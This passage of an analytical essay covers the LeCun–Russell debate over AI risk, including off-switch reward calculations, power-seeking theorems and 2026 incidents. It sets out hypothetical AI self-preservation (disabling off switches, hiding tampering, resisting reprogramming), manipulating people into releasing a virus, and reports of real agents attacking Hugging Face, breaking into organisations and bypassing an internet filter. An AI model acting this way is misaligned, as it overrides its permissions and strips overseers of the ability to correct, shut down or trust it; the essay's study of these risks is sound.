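Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a kind of chairman, asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun knew the argument already. In 2017 Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun now answered that he did understand it. He thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He gave five reasons:

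1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Any competent designer would make it possible to add terms later, when the machine behaves badly in some unforeseen way. Education and laws do this for people.
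4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people can attack it. A virus has far less intelligence than a human and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The safeguard term works as LeCun says. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch, disabling it yields 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. The robot leaves the switch alone because that still yields 0.9. LeCun compared Russell's warning to the observation that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that this is true, but asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

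The calculation supports both Russell's claim that the motive to disable the switch arises without anyone programming it in and LeCun's claim that a designer who anticipates this motive can outweigh it. Russell and LeCun disagree about how well such safeguards will hold in circumstances the designer did not foresee.

A penalty of 0.2 for disabling the off switch is enough to deter the robot when the coffee is worth 1 and the risk of being switched off is 0.1. If the risk rises to 0.3, leaving the switch alone yields 0.7 and disabling it yields 0.78 even after the penalty, so the robot disables it. People are presumably more likely to use the switch once they distrust the robot, which is when they most need it to work. A more valuable job has the same effect as a higher risk. If the errand is worth 10 and the risk is still 0.1, the robot can expect 9 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.78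 if it disables it.

A sensible designer would therefore make the penalty enormous or forbid the robot to touch the switch. That would keep the robot away from the switch, but it might still lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. If locking the door lowers its reward by 0.05, the robot can expect 0.95 instead of 0.9, and no rule about touching switches applies. The designer can add a rule about doors, and then one for each new workaround. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute made this objection in the thread. He wrote that there were too many caveats to include each one in the objective, and that companies had strong incentives to start selling AI before it was safe enough.

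LeCun's point about the finished errand is also correct. Once the coffee is on the desk, the robot would lose 0.02 and gain nothing by disabling the switch. But this gives no protection during the errand, and much of the work people would like to hand over, such as trading shares or running a power grid, never finishes.

Zador objected to the example on different grounds, questioning whether switching off the human would be the robot's best plan. A robot that was not omnipotent would take a considerable risk, he argued, because humans would retaliate or might build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to ensure its survival, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He thought that killing all humans would almost never be the best way to achieve a goal.

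The threat of retaliation can change the robot's choice. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that people notice the tampering and destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee. Disabling the switch then yields 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, slightly less than leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot learns to hide its tampering so well that people notice only one time in a hundred, disabling the switch yields 0.97, and the robot disables it. The threat of retaliation alone therefore keeps a machine safe only until it gets better at hiding what it does.

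Russell replied that Zador might as well deny that 2 + 2 = 4 on the ground that one of the 2s could have been a 3. In the problem Russell had defined, switching off the human was the best plan. He found armed protector robots "frankly terrifying", and a robot that nobody could ever switch off was among the things he wanted to prevent. Zador answered that if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, the killer robot is like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but neither natural nor likely.

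Zador has the stronger argument if the subject is extinction, because killing people would be the easiest way for a machine to deliver coffee only in a very contrived situation. If the subject is existential risk in the wider sense, his forcefield example supports Russell, because everyone would survive but humans would have lost control of the machine.

Russell's own remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, needs no penalty. Suppose the robot believes that people reach for the switch only when the coffee errand is about to do harm, such as when a child is in the way, and that it counts such harm as −1. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 as before, because people stop the one errand in ten that would have done harm. If it disables the switch, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.78. Locking the door gives 0.75, so the designer needs no separate rule about doors.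 The method depends on how reliable the robot thinks people are. If it came to believe that people reach for the switch by mistake eight times in ten, disabling the switch would yield 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.02 = 0.94, so the robot would disable it.

### Who corrects a wrong objective?

Later in the thread, Francesca Rossi of IBM agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a coffee machine able to kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She called aligning machines with human values a research challenge, but was optimistic about it, and asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time". He said the standard way to build AI is to give a system a fixed objective and improve its ability to achieve it, and one of his examples was social media software that picks whatever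 people will click on.

LeCun, who worked at Facebook, pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case, because Facebook's platform was not especially clever but reached billions of people, and its designers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad side effects and acted to correct them, as they do with laws and contracts.

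The facts fit both accounts. Facebook's engineers could correct their mistake because their software made no plans of its own and so could not oppose them. A machine that plans ahead might be able to. If somebody tries to reprogram the coffee robot to fetch tea, it will fail to fetch the coffee, just as it would if they switched it off, so it has the same reason to prevent the change. LeCun's provision for adding terms later works only if the machine lets people add them.

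LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change. Nobody created fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and, in his account, outwitted everyone else. Climate change may not be an existential threat in the strict sense, and companies consist of people, who have ambitions of their own. But LeCun had already undermined his claim by describing an existential threat that nobody designed. Earlier in the thread he had written that society uses laws to correct the aims of companies and governments, which he called superhuman entities, and that its occasional failures to do so are "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

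Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He thought it was reasonable to expect that they would, though it wasn't certain. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with everyone's life. He also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose.

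LeCun replied that if people could build AI systems clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives, they could also build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio, who helped invent these networks, answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a system against one that never changes does not work. The supervising machine would also need reliable objectives, so LeCun's proposal assumes that part of the problem is already solved.

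Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. People cannot predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to change a machine's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to adjust them by training, as with children. He wrote that he and Russell perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a machine with a bad objective that nobody can modify and enough power to threaten humanity. This dispute is much narrower than the one about the Terminator. It still matters because, as Bengio wrote in his last comment, agents' mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react as the agents become more powerful.

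### The power-seeking theorem

Russell's kitchen is a single example, and Zador suspected it was unrepresentative. In December 2019, Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador among the researchers who suspect that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine the machines as human.

Like Russell, they work with Markov decision processes. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats for a given reward. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent in that state could do on average over many possible rewards. Suppose each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome can expect ½. An agent with a choice of two can take the better one and expect ⅔, and with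 a choice of three it can expect ¾. So more options give an agent more power in this sense, whatever it turns out to want.

The result about shutdown rests on counting. Suppose a robot can end up in one of four states, "off" or one of three rooms in a house, and then stays there for ever. Each state has a different reward, and the robot cares only about the long run, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. The four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. With a thousand final states, "off" would get the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand.

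Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for any environment in which the outcomes still possible after one choice include a copy of those possible after another. Whatever the initial rewards, shuffling them among the states produces at least as many cases that favour the larger set of outcomes as cases that favour the smaller. In their example, the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost ends the game, while avoiding it leaves thousands of different outcomes possible. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most rewards, including rewards unrelated to the game's usual score.

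The theorem refutes the charge that instrumental goals are merely human feelings projected onto machines, because its mathematics does not refer to feelings. But it relies on strong assumptions: the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and its policy is perfect. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. "Most rewards" refers to a count of the possible ways to shuffle rewards among states, but engineers choose objectives deliberately. LeCun would say that they will choose one of the six harmless distributions rather than one of the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

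Turner and colleagues also concede that an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone. Pac-Man, for example, does not harm the ghosts by staying alive. Their paper describes a case in which gaining power is a detour for most rewards, and they admit that they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek power will take it from others. Their results, they write, "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The argument for existential risk needs agents with a wide variety of goals to seek enough power to disempower humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that neither this theorem nor an earlier one establishes this.

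### Instrumental goals in trained systems

Turner has become one of the paper's sharper critics. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which does not assume perfect policies or full knowledge of the world. Its result holds if the process that produces the agent's decisions is retargetable, meaning that people can point it at different goals by changing some setting. Many imperfect ways of making decisions qualify, including one that draws a few plans at random and picks the best.

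But Turner now thinks that the first paper contained a serious mistake and that the second only partly corrected it. The 2019 theorem describes agents that pursue their reward perfectly, whereas training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. The resulting system may pursue some other goal, as in goal misgeneralisation, or may follow habits and pursue no goal at all. A fellow researcher had objected early on that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because no real agent comes anywhere near one. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that he had been very wrong to do so. He still finds the theorems interesting for a narrower class of machines that contain a goal of their own and choose plans by how well they serve it.

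In the 2019 thread, LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, he wrote, and the systems then did their work "with no regards to the objective", so they could not spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Three years later he published such a design, for an objective-driven machine whose planner consults the objective before every action. It is much more like Russell's coffee robot than the systems of 2019 were. Russell's robot resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee, and people would depend heavily on guardrails to keep LeCun's machine from resisting too.

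Language models could acquire a survival goal without evolving one. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a recent note in which Bengio gives the instrumental explanation, that staying in operation and gaining control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". He adds that imitation may reinforce the effect, because self-preservation is a pervasive theme in the human writing used to train these models. This weakens the argument from evolution, because language models learned from the writing of a species that evolved. LeCun himself describes them as emulating the people who wrote their training text.

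Geoffrey Hinton is more definite. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", to stay alive and to get more control, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that AI might come to want to "get rid of people" because of subgoals it had worked out for itself, even if nobody had given it a harmful goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example, which is much like Russell's climate control system. Hinton said a moderately intelligent system would conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live in a better world.

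Hinton accepts much of Melanie Mitchell's reply to Russell, since he expects a very intelligent machine to understand what people meant. He worries that understanding will not be enough, because the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not human well-being. He thinks a machine much smarter than people would often take control from them because that is "the way to get stuff done". This is Russell's argument without the mathematics. Hinton's authority does not make it evidence about what trained systems will do, though he does cite recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

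In October 2026 Andrew Ng dismissed attempts to "ascribe AI with a soul", saying that nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it (NDTV Profit, 2026). Like LeCun and Zador's article, this is a fair reply to people who imagine that machines have ambitions. But the coffee robot, unlike a hammer, can compare two ways of getting a job done and choose one that stops its owner from interfering with it, and it can do this without a soul.

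Experiments can test whether trained systems do this, and the 2019 exchange suggests what to look for. Researchers can give an AI system a task, arrange for a shutdown to threaten it, say nothing about survival and see whether the system interferes. If Russell is right, some systems will, and more often when the shutdown would do more harm to the task. If LeCun is right, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown should stop them. LeCun's remark about the finished coffee also suggests a way to tell an instrumental goal from an imitated instinct, because a system that protects itself only to complete its task should stop doing so when the task is done.

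Resisting shutdown would still be very different from wanting to rule. Paul Christiano, who fears an AI takeover more than most, said in lectures in late 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he thought the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

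## Would dangers show up gradually enough to be engineered away?

Facebook's engineers could correct their software because they noticed the harm and nothing stopped them from changing the code. LeCun expects the builders of far more capable machines to be in the same position. Andrew Ng agrees, and both men compare AI to aeroplanes, which used to be very dangerous but became one of the safest ways to travel as engineers built them, found out how they failed, and fixed the faults.

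### The aeroplane comparison

LeCun was already using his comparison with a car without brakes in February 2016, when he wrote on Facebook, half joking, that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. By June 2023 LeCun was using jets as his comparison instead, and Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, covered the Paris event where he made his remark about turbojets in 1930.

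LeCun gave the fullest version of this argument that year in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He said some people imagine that somebody will switch on a superintelligent system, get it slightly wrong and immediately lose control. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet without testing it, putting a thousand people on board and hoping it doesn't blow up. Airliners, he said, took decades of careful engineering to become very safe. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He thought AI safety was the same kind of problem, and that engineers had not begun to solve it because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system.

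He has a point that we can learn little about how often a technology will fail by imagining how it could. A critic in 1930 could have written a long, accurate list of ways a jet engine might kill people, but it would have been almost no help in predicting how often jets would crash ninety years later.

Ng made the same comparison in New Delhi in October 2026. He said people cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but can control them pretty well after repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". NDTV Profit reports that he described the Hugging Face break-in as a set of engineering problems to solve, and credited OpenAI with taking its agents' security much more seriously afterwards. LeCun had gone further in Seoul a few days earlier. According to 박, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that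 AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cites a similar opinion from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the dangers will not be sudden and people will have time to change course.

Aviation had several advantages that AI may not have. Each generation of aircraft was only somewhat faster or larger than the one before, so engineers met new faults a few at a time. A crash killed the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but everyone else survived and could learn from it. Investigators could usually find the wreckage. And when an aircraft proved unsafe, it was grounded until engineers had repaired it.

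The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had all these advantages, and its makers still struggled to make it safe. It entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, and the airline, BOAC, grounded its fleet. Engineers guessed at the likely causes, including fire, and modified the aircraft, which resumed carrying passengers on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked at the corner of an opening in the cabin. Their findings made later airliners safer, but the two crashes had killed 56 people. In a note on LeCun's interview, TIME's editors pointed out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety.

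If an accident kills everyone, nobody is left to fix the design. Suppose developers must go through 20 serious failures to learn how to make advanced AI safe, and each failure has an independent 1 percent chance of being irreversible. The chance of surviving all 20 is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. LeCun uses the same calculation to argue that long answers from language models go off course. He would probably reject the 1 percent figure, and engineers can lower the risk as they learn. But the risk may also rise as the systems become more capable. That did not happen with aeroplanes, because no crash of a larger aircraft could threaten humanity.

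### LeCun and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom LeCun named in the TIME interview, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He believes developers must get the first sufficiently powerful system right because they will not get a second try. He and LeCun argued about this on Twitter in April 2023.

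Much of the exchange was personal. LeCun thought it was dangerous and irresponsible to tell the public that such machines threatened humanity. He compared it to scaremongering about an asteroid and worried about its effect on depressed teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a senior employee at Facebook, and that Facebook had itself contributed to plenty of teenage depression.

LeCun repeated his 2019 argument that laws already keep companies, which he counts as superhuman, under control. Yudkowsky doubted that companies are superhuman in the relevant sense, saying it was not clear that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension". Chess gives this some support, since Garry Kasparov won a 1999 game against a team of thousands of players who voted on their moves over the internet. But a reader of the exchange pointed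 out that most work is less like chess, because more people can do more of it at once, and a company builds more cars than any genius could. Another critic, Daniel Eth, cited the East India Company, which raised armies and conquered much of India. The British government eventually took control of its territories, but only after about a century, too late to help the people the company had conquered.

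Around the same time, LeCun wrote that if nobody worked out how to make such systems safe, the worst that could happen was that "we won't deploy them". Readers argued about whether this meant he saw no risk at all. Paul Christiano thought they should distinguish the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat coming and stop. He thought LeCun was making something like the second claim, which implies support for measuring AI's dangers and for institutions able to slow development if the risk becomes large. He wrote that the important disagreement was therefore about how much warning people would get, and how reliably companies like Meta would stop if they could not make their systems safe.

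Other proponents expected that noticing the danger and stopping would both be difficult. One of them, commenting on LeCun's 2019 debate with Russell, admitted that this expectation is weak evidence, because everyone thinks their own job is hard and safety researchers would say the same even if everything was going to be fine.

### How gradual is gradual?

LeCun called the "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it almost overnight, "utterly impossible". Christiano sympathised, but thought the phrase too strong even for the most extreme version. He also suspected that LeCun was dismissing takeoffs that last months, which Christiano thought more than 10 percent likely.

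Christiano is one of the best-known defenders of gradual progress among the proponents, but the progress he describes is much faster than most people would call gradual. In a 2018 essay he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes more than 23 years. Someone who believes in a slow takeoff could therefore expect more economic change in five years than people now see in a generation.

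How much warning people get depends on the speed of progress as well as its smoothness. Suppose an ability such as hacking improves smoothly, first causing trouble at some level and becoming impossible to contain at eight times that level, which is three doublings later. If it doubles every four months, people have a year to respond, and a safeguard that takes six months to develop will be ready in time. If it doubles every month, they have three months, and the same safeguard will be three months late.

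The 2026 measurements are mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In September it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sudden jump. This fits LeCun's view. But a steady average can hide rapid change in a single ability. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In March the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. In September OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

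In Seoul, LeCun said that present AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter a great deal to his argument, because building better AI is mostly mathematics and software. A system would need these abilities to speed up its own improvement, which is the route to superintelligence that Hubinger fears. Progress in LeCun's many separate fields may well be gradual until AI systems do most of the research in all of them.

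### The material limits

Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar give a more concrete reason to expect warning. In Noema, they accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask how it could physically wipe people out. They write that species have exterminated others in three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, and by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips, raw materials and cables. It cannot hunt people, and people control its effect on the climate.

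Richards and colleagues argue that a machine that understood its dependence on people would try to preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory, and handled all the logistics. The path to such an economy would be long, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. The same is true of autonomous weapons and of new data centres, which "do not build themselves". They conclude that people will know in advance if extinction is becoming a more credible danger.

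Proponents can accept most of this. They too expect that a rational machine would keep people alive and behave well while it needed them. But its good behaviour during that time is then little evidence of what it will do once it no longer needs them. The checkpoints remain, but they help only if people use them, and factory owners who automate to save money are unlikely to treat each new robot as a warning.

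Richards and colleagues also point out that intelligence does not decide which species survive. In the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good reply to anyone who says that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. But the plants did not intend to kill anything, so the example also supports the proponents' view that a species can die out as a side effect.

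A September 2026 CNN report, also published by Scripps News, covered both sides' views on how AI could cause human extinction. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, responded to the suggestion that an AI system could design a plague by comparing making a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He said the parts must come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. If a design were enough, he said, developing drugs would be very easy. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply of materials.

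The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo largely supports him. In the early 1990s it had money, a laboratory and trained scientists, but its attempts to attack Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. It did make the nerve gas sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Police raided its buildings only afterwards. The physical difficulties saved far more people than the controls did, and a more capable adviser might have helped the cult overcome those difficulties.

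Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied to Xing's side that a machine would not need hands. People already ask AI systems which experiments to run, he said, so a much smarter system could trick somebody into making and releasing a virus. It might also pay them to do it. Most firms that sell laboratory services never meet their customers, and supply controls offer little protection if the customer is a licensed scientist who believes the work is harmless. This answers the objection that software cannot touch anything, but not Xing's Lego argument, because the person in the laboratory still has to get every step right.

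Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggested that a self-improving system might instead use automated laboratories, or robots that can build energy plants and more robots. At some point, he said, people would "silently cross the point of no return". If people didn't notice the crossing, the checkpoints would give no warning. But Soares's example was Elon Musk's planned army of robots, which Musk has repeatedly failed to deliver on time. The current state of robotics supports Richards's view, at least for now.

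Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Their control systems are not connected to the public internet, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. This isolation is a real obstacle, but a person can get around it by carrying in a USB drive.

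Richards and colleagues anticipated this answer in 2023. They conceded that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They proposed teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Such training helps, but companies that use it still lose money to fraud. They can absorb those losses, so the training does not have to work every time.

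### What the companies stopped in 2026

LeCun expected developers to hold back a system they could not make safe, and in 2026 they had several occasions to do so. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks the part of reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It announced this on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

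In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

After the August pauses, OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI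 said it would resume only once it was confident it had further safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These events look much like Ng's account of aviation. The failures were visible and survivable, and the companies stopped work and looked for fixes, at considerable cost. OpenAI held back a model it could have sold. Proponents who predicted that no company would ever stop for safety were wrong.

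The case also resembles the Comet in a less comforting way. OpenAI repaired what it thought was wrong and restarted its largest run on 28 August, but a little over three weeks later another agent got round its controls. The first explanation of a fault is often incomplete in engineering, but this would be a poor way to learn with a system that could do irreversible harm the second time. The aviation comparison also depends on failures being noticed quickly, as airliner crashes are, and these failures were less visible. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible, and more than three months passed between Anthropic's earliest break-in and its disclosure.

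In 2023 LeCun and Ng argued together against a six-month halt to developing more powerful systems, as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records, and in Seoul LeCun still opposed slowing down. This is consistent with his comparison with aircraft, since airlines ground an aircraft that has shown a fault, but nobody grounded the whole industry in advance because jets might crash. His position depends on the first serious AI fault being one that humanity can survive, as every AI fault so far has been.

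Engineering dangers away also depends on companies continuing to stop when they have strong reasons to carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did pause some training that summer, so it is still willing to stop in some circumstances. But the new policy allows it to continue in a close race, when stopping would set it back most and haste is most likely to cause mistakes.

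In aviation, regulators make this decision rather than the manufacturer. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing still defended the aircraft after the second. Regulators in China, Europe and finally the United States grounded it, and the US regulator did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months. The United States has no regulator with that power over AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop, and OpenAI will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

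## Do today's AI systems show signs of the feared behaviour?

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, as LeCun expects, weaker forms of the danger should appear first. A **precursor** is a weaker form of a dangerous behaviour or ability that present systems would already show if the feared outcome were on its way. Sceptics often say that there are none. They may mean that present systems lack the abilities a dangerous machine would need, or that they do not behave in the feared way, for instance by evading people's control. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system can have a strong ability without trying to evade control, as a chess engine does, or try to evade control without being able to.

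Both claims are testable. LeCun has publicly named things he says AI systems cannot do, so his claims about their abilities are easier to check than most people's.

### What a model can learn from text

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that some facts are too obvious for anyone to write down. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. He said that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as "GPT-5000". The main GPT model at the time was GPT-3.

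He was wrong about the example. Within about a year, newer models in the series could correctly predict what happens to the object. Even if no text explains the effect directly, many novels describe people bumping into tables and spilling tea, and a model predicts the next word of such a passage better if it has learned how moving a table affects the things on it.

LeCun had a broader argument, which he put into numbers in January 2024 in TIME's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in a little over 10¹⁵ bytes by sight, more than 50 times as much as the text.

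The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as what they saw the second before. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, and they still learn that when a table moves, the cup on it moves too.

LeCun may nevertheless be right that describing the physical world is easier than acting in it. In June 2025 his group at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot footage. It guided a robot arm to pick up and put down unfamiliar objects in rooms it had never seen, succeeding in roughly 65 to 80 percent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a four-year-old would succeed more often.

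### Is it cleverer than a cat?

LeCun also told TIME that researchers would have to reach "cat-level intelligence" before human-level intelligence, and that they were still very far from it. That October, according to TechSpot, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that language models were not as smart as a house cat.

LeCun's comparison of chatbots with cats is hard to disprove because nobody has devised a test that both could take. A cat can judge a jump to a shelf it has never seen but cannot write code. Of the abilities LeCun says language models lack, however, reasoning is the easiest to check, because mathematics contains long arguments that are either right or wrong.

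On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

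Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The next day the organisations that look after Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is conventional software that follows its rules literally and works nothing like Claude, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another written in a different programming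 language. This makes using one program to check another's work less circular than it may sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on his university's computers. In Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations the results depend on, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge proved at the same time.

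A kernel cannot check whether a Lean theorem means what mathematicians think it means, so it would accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. In this case, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein explains on his site why the formal statements have the intended meaning.

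The proof is almost certainly correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, since it wrote its rules before anyone expected a proof like this.

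Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A human may also have found a proof independently. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. Even so, LeCun's statement to TIME that language models "can't really reason" no longer holds in mathematics, and he had already begun to make an exception for mathematics in Seoul.

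### Cars, robots and a strange kind of superintelligence

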